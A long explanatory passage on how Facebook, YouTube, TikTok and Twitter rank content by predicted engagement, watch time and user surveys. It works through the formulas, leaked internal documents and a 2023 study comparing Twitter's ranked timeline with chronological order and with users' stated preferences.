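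Political parties gave similar accounts. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff wrote that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, and nobody compared these parties with any the change had not affected. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries described the same incentive.

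Evidence from outside Facebook is mixed. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* summarises another study, which found that engagement with local Republican parties' pages had risen by autumn 2018 on Facebook but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that they couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Being divisive evidently didn't guarantee an audience, since Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while ABC News lost 12%.

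### The downstream term

Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Most terms in a value formula concern what the viewer will do, but this one also counted what other people would do later.

A simplified calculation shows how much such a term can add to a post's score. Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and the reshare would lead other people to write ten long comments. The viewer's own reshare adds 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 points, to the expected total. The comments add 0.01 × 10 × 30, or 3 points, before any discount for closeness. The post can reach the top of the viewer's feed mainly because of these expected comments, which the viewer might never read.

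Early tests showed that reducing the term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect. Facebook's internal plan *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* calls the effects on misinformation "proven", also without a figure.

The plan proposed a month-long test of removing the term from all posts in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Facebook's software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in those countries, so exempting only civic posts left much of the problem in place. The test would also slow down posts that were spreading quickly and demote reshares two or more steps from the original post. It would assign 3% of users to the three changes and 1% to a control group. Staff would judge the results by the amount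 of inflammatory content and misinformation, and by MSI and sessions.

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg about a wider change. She reported to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing it, but she wrote that Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This condition was hard to meet because Facebook was by then using MSI to decide whether it could correct MSI itself. The downstream term promoted posts that would set off comments and reshares, which MSI counted, so removing the term was likely to lower MSI even if users were better off without it.

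Demoting individual harmful posts wasn't a reliable substitute. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook could penalise a post it judged to be bad by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed with half that many.

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

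### The price of an angry reaction

The points for emoji reactions were easier to change, but Facebook still took about three years to stop rewarding anger. Merrill and Oremus trace the weight of a reaction, measured in likes, through these stages.

| | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook originally gave every emoji reaction the same weight, which was higher than that of a "like" because choosing an emoji took more effort and suggested a stronger response. But some people used "angry" to show that they disliked a post, as Zuckerberg had once encouraged them to do, and the formula responded by showing more posts of the same kind.

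By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed giving the reactions different weights. Some objected that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts provoking it may be essential to protest movements. Facebook abandoned a worldwide change at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that caution had won. After further research showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of those reactions.

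Research was only part of the reason for choosing zero. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff describe asking the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

Angry reactions made up a small part of the total. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have earned about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of the total for likes. "Love" would have earned 55 billion. The weight mattered for individual posts, because 1,000 angry reactions counted as much as 5,000 likes.

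Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised Merrill and Oremus for placing important context late in their article. It rewrote their opening to describe engineers deciding how much each of five new signals was worth. The new opening fairly describes how the weight for "angry" began, since Facebook valued "love" just as highly, but it doesn't explain why the weight stayed above zero after the 2019 findings.

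After the cut to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unchanged. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. But Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments around the same time, so those changes may have contributed to the improvement.

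### Asking people about the posts

In 2019 Facebook began asking users whether posts were worth their time. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, says the company used the answers to move similar posts up or down the feed. Gupta argued that the surveys gave a more complete picture of value than engagement alone, because they mostly reached people when they weren't reacting to a post. In April 2021 she announced further surveys on whether posts were inspiring, and a study of what people wanted to see less of, including posts with many angry reactions.

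Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". This differs from asking whether a post was worth their time, because someone can find a post worthwhile and still think it harms others. Users were more likely to choose "bad for the world" for posts that had reached a large audience, a finding that alarmed some employees.

Facebook trained a model on these answers to demote such posts, then weakened the demotion because people were opening the app less. A 2020 New York Times article, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, describes the two versions. The version Facebook approved covered more posts but demoted each of them less. It left more objectionable material in the feed than the stronger version, but didn't reduce sessions or time spent. In an internal summary, staff called the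 stronger version's results good except for the fall in sessions.

The forum user skybrian called this "almost a smoking gun", but added that it would be reasonable, before acting, to find out why sessions had fallen. People might have visited less because their feeds had become less gripping, or because the model was hiding posts they had good reason to read, such as bad news about their own town. The number of visits doesn't show which explanation is right.

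### Facebook's replies

Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some societies had been growing for decades. Facebook's own researchers had made a weaker claim than the one he denied. They had written that the ranking rewarded angry and sensational posts, which could be true even if Facebook had little effect on polarisation. Backstrom conceded that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and said the company had a team to limit the damage.

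A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests of MSI before launch, and that MSI was no "sea change" because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. The weight of the angry reaction partly supports her, since the ranking already counted one as five likes in 2017.

Zuckerberg objected that critics were using leaked documents selectively to "paint a false picture", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* reports. Selective use could make the harms look more typical than they were, but it wouldn't change the point values or what Stepanov wrote about the conditions for a launch.

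In written answers to the Senate in April 2021, Facebook (2021) said that it didn't judge its teams by any single metric and would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. The disputed decisions, however, concerned changes that reduced harmful content but threatened to reduce use. In both the downstream and "bad for the world" cases, executives were unwilling to accept a material loss of activity.

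### What Meta predicts now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now publicly describes Feed as using more than 100 prediction models, rather than centring on a single measure like MSI. The models' influence varies by person and by type of post. The stated goal has also broadened, from giving priority to friends and family in 2018 to covering people, interests and ideas that users find valuable, whether or not they already have a connection to the source.

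One model still predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post. Meta defines this as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it", so viewing a post without responding to it can apparently count. In January 2018, by contrast, Mosseri said that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing interactions between people.

Another model, which closely resembles the downstream term, predicts how many additional comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. Meta sorts its main predictions into three groups by how well they indicate value, and generally uses the top group most often. The prediction of additional comments is in the top group, along with predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time. The prediction that a user will find the post worth their time appears to be in the second group,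 because Meta lists each group alphabetically and the alphabetical order restarts shortly before it.

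## YouTube and TikTok: watch time as a measure of value

YouTube had been ranking videos by watch time for almost six years when Mosseri said in 2018 that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time. Watch time is the number of seconds someone spends on a video. It suits a video site because most people who enjoy a video watch it without liking or commenting. TikTok relies on it too. But people also watch things they later regret, and YouTube has since tried to identify which watch time its viewers valued.

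### From clicks to watch time

YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, when its homepage showed everyone much the same popular videos. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by vice president of engineering Cristos Goodrow, gives the company's reasons for the signals it added later.

YouTube first measured value by clicks, on the theory that people only click on videos they want to watch. By 2011 it had learned that people often click on a video and don't watch it. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several promising thumbnails and each time finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. Measuring by clicks counts each of those videos as a success, even though none of them was what the fan wanted.

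YouTube changed its Suggested Videos in March 2012 to favour watch time, and did the same for search later that year. The old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks. In an August post explaining the change to creators, YouTube gave cleavage thumbnails as an example of the result. The new system favoured videos that would increase the total time a viewer spent on YouTube, including time on later videos in the same session.

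One reason the post gave was that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. The others were commercial: more viewing meant more revenue for YouTube's partners, and the company wanted to compete with the several hours a day that households spent watching television. The claim about happiness is weakly supported. The post cited longer average views as evidence that the new recommendations were better, but these show only that people watched more, not that they were happier.

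According to YouTube, views fell by 20% as soon as it added watch time to its ranking. A team that judged launches by views would have cancelled the change, so YouTube had to change how it measured success at the same time.

Accounts differ on whether total viewing rose. YouTube's August post reported an immediate increase. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported a fall in total time, although the average view had lengthened by about 16.5%, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. With 20% fewer views, that would leave total time about 7% lower (0.80 × 1.165 = 0.932). This calculation is inconclusive because the two percentages may cover different months and different parts of the site.

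### How a click model learned to predict seconds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube built watch time into the training objective. YouTube took a standard model for predicting clicks, rather than training one to predict seconds directly, and changed how much each training example counted. If the user clicked on the video shown, the example's weight was the number of seconds the user then watched, and otherwise it was 1.

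Let y be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, let T be the seconds watched, and let p be the model's output. The loss for one showing becomes

loss = −T · y · log(p) − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Now suppose the log contains N showings that look identical to the model, and k of them drew a click. Adding up the losses gives

total loss = −(sum of T) · log(p) − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where (sum of T)/p equals (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives

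p/(1 − p) = (sum of T)/(N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The right-hand side is the total seconds watched divided by the number of showings without a click. If clicks are rare, that number is close to the total number of showings, so the odds are approximately the average watch time per showing. The blogger srome set out the full derivation in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* because the paper covers it only briefly and many readers had been puzzled.

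If 1,000 showings lead to 20 clicks, and the people who click watch for 300 seconds on average, the total watch time is 6,000 seconds. The learned odds are then 6,000/980, or about 6.1, which is only 2% above the true average of 6,000/1,000, or 6.0 seconds per showing. YouTube wanted these odds, not the model's output p. Here p is about 0.86, which is far too high to be a click probability when only 2% of showings led to a click.

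The error grows with the click rate because the odds equal the true average divided by (1 − click rate). The odds are 25% too high at a click rate of 20% and double the true average at 50%. The method therefore slightly favours videos that attract many clicks.

That flattery is small compared with the effect of the whole change. The table compares the Wimbledon highlights with an invented video that has a misleading thumbnail.

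| | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Average seconds per click | Seconds per showing | Learned odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading thumbnail | 60 | 20 | 1.2 | 1,200/940 = 1.3 |
| Match highlights | 20 | 300 | 6.0 | 6,000/980 = 6.1 |

A click model would score the misleading video three times as high as the highlights, whereas the weighted model scores the highlights almost five times as high.

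Engineers at X and Facebook express judgements about value mainly in the value formula, but YouTube's 2016 method puts one in the training objective. It weights each clicked example by the number of seconds watched, which changes the model's best prediction. Applying the same weight to clicked and unclicked examples would not. The method treats every second of viewing as equally valuable, whatever the viewer was watching, and YouTube would have had to retrain the model to change that. Covington and colleagues used live A/B tests to make the final decision on a new model.

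The technique is still used. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) calls log loss weighted by viewing time "commonly employed", and proposes replacing it with a loss function designed for data that are mostly zeros with some positive values. The paper reports that the new loss increased viewing time and revenue in a live test. *SurvEval* (2026) keeps the weighting and applies it separately to clicks, watch time, likes and shares. It then adds up the results using weights that engineers set by hand.

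### Asking viewers whether the time was worth it

YouTube then realised that some watch time is worth more than other watch time. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been using YouTube to learn a language or improve his cooking. YouTube didn't want viewers to regret the time they spent watching, so it began asking some of them to rate a video from one to five stars. The company counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

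Most views never get a rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing ratings from the ones it had. Staff keep some ratings out of the training data and check the predictions against them. Goodrow didn't publish the results of those checks, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the predictions are.

A simple version of valued watch time multiplies expected watch time by the probability of a high rating. Suppose a guide to fixing a tap has an expected watch time of 6.0 seconds per showing and a 90% chance of getting four or five stars from someone who watches it. A compilation of car crashes has an expected watch time of 7.5 seconds and a 60% chance. Ranking by watch time would put the compilation first, but ranking by valued watch time would put the guide first, with 5.4 seconds against 4.5.

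The star survey changes little if YouTube's viewers rarely choose a score below four, like the survey respondents Cunningham and colleagues described, because nearly all watch time is then valued watch time. Valued watch time is also still measured in minutes, so an hour-long video that earns four stars contributes twelve times as much as a five-minute video that earns five.

YouTube considers more than viewers' satisfaction when it recommends videos. Goodrow observed that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. The company pays people to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains models to imitate their judgements, and demotes what it calls borderline content however highly viewers are predicted to rate it. Demoting videos doesn't necessarily reduce watch time. When YouTube demoted salacious and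 tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. YouTube reported this figure itself, and Goodrow gave no further details of the test.

### The 2019 design: engagement and satisfaction together

By 2019, the ranking system that chose which video to suggest next used satisfaction as well as watch time. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) started from what they called a misalignment between users' recorded behaviour and a video's true usefulness to them. For example, a user can click on a video and end up disliking it.

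Their model predicts engagement (clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings) for each of a few hundred candidate videos. It learns to predict yes-or-no actions using cross-entropy loss, as in the earlier example of likes. For quantities such as time or a rating, it uses squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual values.

YouTube then combined the predictions by what the paper calls "weighted multiplication". Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results:

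score = (expected watch time)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b

The exponents a and b act like weights in a sum. In the earlier example, the crash compilation leads the tap guide by a factor of 1.25 on watch time, and the guide leads by a factor of 1.5 on satisfaction. With a set to 1, the compilation ranks first until b reaches about 0.55, where 1.5^b equals 1.25. Above that value, the guide ranks first.

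Multiplying has a practical advantage over adding. In a sum, engineers have to decide how many seconds of viewing a like is worth, and that number changes if they measure time in minutes instead. In a product, a change of units multiplies every video's score by the same number, so the order doesn't change. Somebody still has to choose b, which is a judgement about value. According to Zhao and colleagues, staff tuned the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, but this doesn't explain how they decided when one improved and the other got worse.

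The live tests compared different neural network designs. The older design used the same layers for every prediction. The newer one contained several small sub-networks, called experts, and mixed their outputs differently for each prediction. This helps when two predictions, such as watching and rating, depend on different things. The engagement metric below is time spent watching recommended videos, and the satisfaction metric comes from survey ratings.

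| Design | Multiplications per prediction run | Engagement | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | Baseline | Baseline |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Both metrics rose in every row, so at this stage YouTube could improve its predictions without sacrificing time or satisfaction. More than half of the largest satisfaction gain came from making the model bigger, since the larger model with shared layers already produced a 1.89% gain. The tests don't measure what YouTube gained by predicting satisfaction, because every version did so.

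In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learned how much of a video's popularity came from its place on the list. YouTube ignored that part of the prediction when ranking new videos. This raised engagement by 0.24%, but the paper does not report its effect on satisfaction.

### What YouTube now says it optimises

YouTube's public language has changed very little since Goodrow's post. As of June 2026, YouTube's *Recommendations* described the core job as finding videos that people want to watch "and that will give them value", a phrase Goodrow had also used. In February 2026, YouTube's help page for creators was more specific, listing two goals for the algorithm: helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising "long-term viewer satisfaction". The signals it listed included how long people watch, how much of a video they watch, what they ignore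 or dismiss, and their survey responses.

Neither page mentions valued watchtime, but YouTube's engineers still use the term. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, describes a two-step system. A large network called the User Engagement Model predicts responses such as clicks, saves and dismissals. A second, usually smaller, component uses those predictions to select what to recommend. Engineers train this component by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to increase a number called a reward.

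Zhang and colleagues don't disclose the reward, which now does much of what the hand-tuned exponents did in 2019. If it consists mostly of watch time, the system will optimise for watch time, however many kinds of satisfaction the first network predicts. If it gives a lot of weight to survey ratings, the same predictions could produce a different feed.

The paper reports how YouTube judged its changes. One test added ten predictions about combinations of actions to the notification system, such as whether a user would open a notification and also visit the app. YouTube then sent 7.21% fewer notifications, and 1.05% fewer people opted out of them. Daily active users rose by 0.17% and valued watch time by 0.19%. The gain in daily users is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.32%, but it didn't come from sending more notifications. In the panel that suggests the next video,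 another change raised valued watch time across YouTube by 0.08% and cut showings of low-quality videos by 0.42%.

These results show that YouTube's launch metrics include something beyond time and visits. It is hard to judge how far beyond, because Zhang and colleagues warn that the metrics may be proprietary variants of the ones they name. Valued watch time in 2026 may not be the measure Goodrow defined, with its four-star cut-off. If it is, it measures satisfaction with each video separately, so it could miss the regret of a viewer who gave every video four stars but wished they had not spent the evening watching.

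### TikTok's leaked formula

TikTok didn't publish its formula itself. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported on an internal document that an employee had leaked. According to Gizmodo, its title was "TikTok Algo 101", and a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine and said the company had written it for less technical staff. It contained this equation:

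score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The Times didn't define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the natural reading, in which P is a predicted probability, E is an estimated amount, and V is the value TikTok places on each outcome. On that reading, the formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and X use. Time spent watching fits the E for playtime much better than the length of the video, which is what Gizmodo took playtime to mean, because TikTok knows the length of every video and wouldn't need to estimate it.

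The document called the equation "highly simplified" and gave no values for V, so readers can't tell how much watch time matters compared with likes. Playtime is an amount of time and a like is a probability, so the relative sizes of the two terms depend on V. If TikTok expects someone to watch for 20 seconds and estimates a 5% chance of a like, the two terms are equal only when V_like is 400 times V_playtime.

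A Wall Street Journal experiment earlier that year gave some evidence about the balance. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the newspaper ran about 100 automated accounts with assigned interests and found that watch time was the most important signal, including whether an account paused on a video or watched it again. TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real people, who have varied interests. That is a fair objection to conclusions about how narrow people's feeds become, but it applies less to the finding that the feed responds strongly to viewing.

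The document was more explicit about goals than most public statements are, listing four: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. Above these was an "ultimate goal" of adding daily active users, which TikTok pursued through retention and time spent. In a flowchart, TikTok also judged the quality of creators' work by how often they posted, whether they stayed, and whether they earned money. In *TikTok considers monetization and creator retention in judging recommendation algorithm* (Kastrenakes, 2021), a spokesperson said that creators' earnings were not an input to the algorithm but a result of optimising for user satisfaction. The flowchart and the spokesperson's account could both be accurate, since a company can track an outcome without including it in the ranking score.

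TikTok's engineers also knew that the highest-scoring video was not always the best one to show. According to the document, a user who kept seeing the same kind of video would "quickly get bored and close the app". The document suggested limiting similar videos within a day, occasionally forcing in something new, and penalising creators who asked viewers for likes. Since the stated reason for variety was to stop people leaving, it served retention as well as the viewer.

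In its public account of June 2020, TikTok had described the feed in terms of interest. Tech Brew (2020) summarised the strong signals as watching a video from beginning to end, sharing it and following its creator, and the weak ones as language, country and device type. The leaked document added a formula and a business goal. The public account emphasised finishing a video, and Tubefilter (2020) noted that finishing a longer one was a particularly strong indication of interest. The formula counts playtime, so a short clip that everyone finishes does well on completion but badly on playtime.

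### Duration bias

Someone who watches for sixty seconds may have seen all of a one-minute clip or a tenth of a ten-minute video. Both count equally in raw watch time, which favours long videos because they have more seconds to watch. Completion rate, the share of a video that someone watches, is ten times higher for the clip, and using it favours short videos. According to Tubefilter (2021), a creator asked Goodrow whether it is better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. The ten-minute video has half a minute more watch time, but its completion rate is 30%, compared with 50% for the shorter one.

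In 2012 YouTube reported that some creators were shortening their videos to raise the share watched, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. It told both groups that these tactics might not work, because it was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session and a padded video can drive viewers away. Counting the whole session helps short videos, since a good one can lead to another, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular 60 seconds of viewing was a sign of interest.

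Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, proposed a correction and tested it on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They argue that a video's length affects the data in two ways. People tend to spend more seconds on longer videos, which a model should learn. But a system that aims for watch time also shows long videos more often, so its training data over-represent them. The correction is meant to remove the second effect and keep the first.

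Their method compares each view only with views of videos of similar length. It sorts videos into groups by duration and converts the seconds watched into a quantile, meaning the share of views in the same group that were shorter. The model learns to predict that quantile. Suppose that three-quarters of views of one-minute clips last less than 55 seconds, and three-quarters of views of ten-minute videos last less than 180 seconds. Someone who watches exactly that much of each produces these figures:

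| | One-minute clip | Ten-minute video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds watched | 55 | 180 |
| Completion rate | 92% | 30% |
| Quantile among similar videos | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ten-minute video scores much higher on seconds watched, and the clip scores much higher on completion. Their quantiles are equal because the person watched each for longer than three-quarters of viewers watch similar videos. A model trained on quantiles has to learn which videos hold a particular person's attention unusually well, because it can't reduce its error just by learning that people spend more seconds on long videos.

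The last step converts the predicted quantile back into seconds, using the records for videos of that length. A prediction of 0.75 becomes 55 seconds for the clip and 180 for the longer video. If the platform ranks by those seconds, the longer video still comes well ahead. Zhan and colleagues were trying to predict watch time more accurately, not to give short videos an equal chance. They report that the more accurate predictions substantially increased video consumption on Kuaishou.

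A platform that did want to give short and long videos an equal chance could rank by the quantile, but this has drawbacks. If the ten-minute videos on an app really are better than its clips on average, comparing videos only with others of similar length hides the difference. Also, someone who would happily have watched for ten minutes and someone who was about to leave both record 60 seconds on a one-minute clip because the clip ends, so they get the same quantile. Researchers are still working on such problems, and *DADF* (2026) cites one proposal that replaces recorded viewing with "counterfactual watch time", an estimate of how long the person would have kept watching if the video had been longer.

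## Twitter's ranking compared with what users say they want

Even accurate predictions of watch time or replies can't show whether people want more of what they watched or replied to. One way to find out is to ask people about the items that a real ranking chose for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter in February 2023.

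Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. If the two matched, Twitter's ranking should have done clearly better than a chronological list at showing people tweets they said they wanted.

### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 806 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online marketplace for paid research tasks. Participants lived in the United States, were at least 18, and said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part up to four times over 17 days and were paid $10 each time. Together they gave 1,730 usable sets of answers.

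Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their Twitter homepage while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the participant's chronological timeline. They left out advertisements. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both lists.

Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two lists mixed together in random order. The study was an audit of what Twitter had selected rather than a randomised trial of how a feed changes people, because participants weren't assigned to use one feed or the other. But each person rated both of their own timelines, so differences between participants can't explain the results.

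For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. They also said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they rated its political leaning and said whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" this one when they used Twitter.

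### What Twitter's ranking selected

Twitter's ranking chose angrier tweets. On a scale from 0 to 4, tweet authors' anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological timeline and 0.55 in the ranked one. The share of tweets that showed no anger was 82% in the chronological timeline and 74% in the ranked one. These percentages come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

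The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' chronological timelines varied. An effect of 0.47 means the ranking shifted the average by roughly half a standard deviation. A dash means the researchers calculated the effect only across all tweets, counting non-political tweets as zero.

| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets only |
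| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

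The ranked tweets made participants feel more of all four emotions, with the largest increase in anger. The researchers had expected them to make participants happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for effects on retention. Participants also saw hostility towards the author's opponents in 44% of the political tweets that Twitter ranked highly, compared with 37% of those in the chronological timeline.

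Participants were slightly more likely to want the tweets in the ranked timeline overall, but less likely to want its political tweets. The two timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the small overall gain must have come from tweets about other subjects.

| Do you want tweets like this? | Chronological | Ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
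| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Twitter's ranking increased the share of unwanted political tweets by about a third, but participants still wanted more than half of the political tweets it chose. This is evidence that engagement is a flawed proxy for what people want from political content, but it doesn't show that Twitter was mostly giving people things they disliked.

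Anger may not be the only reason for the lower ratings, because some participants may have rejected tweets they disagreed with, whatever the tone. Among left-leaning participants, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline and 16% in the ranked one. Among right-leaning participants, left-leaning tweets made up about 21% in both.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that references to opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. A model that accurately predicts sharing would learn this pattern, which is a plausible reason for engagement-based ranking to favour such tweets.

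Participants' own politics could have affected how angry or hostile they thought a tweet was. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the tweets and their authors. Its answers gave similar results, with a larger increase in anger among political tweets. GPT-4 couldn't judge whether participants wanted to see a tweet, so this check supports the findings about content more than those about preference.

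### A timeline built from people's answers

The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets from the two original lists, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards its author's political opponents. A hostile tweet that the participant wanted still scored 0.5, more than any tweet they were indifferent to, so the penalty only affected choices between tweets they had rated equally.

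The table compares all three with the chronological timeline, again in standard deviations and across all tweets.

| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, with hostility penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | No clear difference |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
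| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility, although the resulting timeline was still slightly angrier than the chronological one. This ranking also made readers considerably happier.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences made timelines less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Readers were still willing to see attacks on their opponents, which made up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's timeline and 33% in the stated-preference one.

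The timeline with the hostility penalty halved that share to 17% without making participants want the tweets less or increasing the share of tweets from their own side. This improvement came from the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, since participants' answers alone hadn't favoured the less hostile tweets.

Neither simulation shows what a platform could achieve in practice. The researchers chose ten tweets from about eighteen, after removing duplicates, and Twitter had already selected around half of those for engagement. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that participants would have welcomed. But the researchers also knew each participant's answer about every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them.

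### Limits of the comparison

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. People aged 18 to 34 made up 53% of participants, against 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, against 43%. All participants were also willing to install a browser extension for money. The study covers one platform in one month, and X has since replaced the ranking model it examined.

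Factors other than predicted engagement also shaped Twitter's timeline that month. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, roughly 8% of the total, compared with 151 times in the chronological ones. The next most common account, the US president's, appeared 295 times. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets. Musk denied it, but the researchers thought the amplification of his tweets was abnormally high.

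Chronological order has its own bias, since it favours accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and only 14 times in the ranked ones. News agencies tend to write in a flat tone, so some of the difference in anger may be due to the chronological timelines containing more news reports.

The effects on feelings about political opponents are immediate reactions to single tweets and may not last. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment that gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds found no significant change in hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. But like any A/B test, it would not detect effects that reach both the treatment and control groups, such as people learning to write angrier posts.

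In the preference question, "tweets like this" could mean tweets by the same author, on the same subject or in the same tone. The question allowed only three answers, so a tweet that someone mildly enjoyed counted as much as one they would have hated to miss. Participants answered it after questions about anger and, for political tweets, hostility, which might have made them less willing to say yes to a hostile tweet. Hostile tweets were more common in the ranked timeline, so this could have widened the gap.

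### The impulsive self and the reflective self

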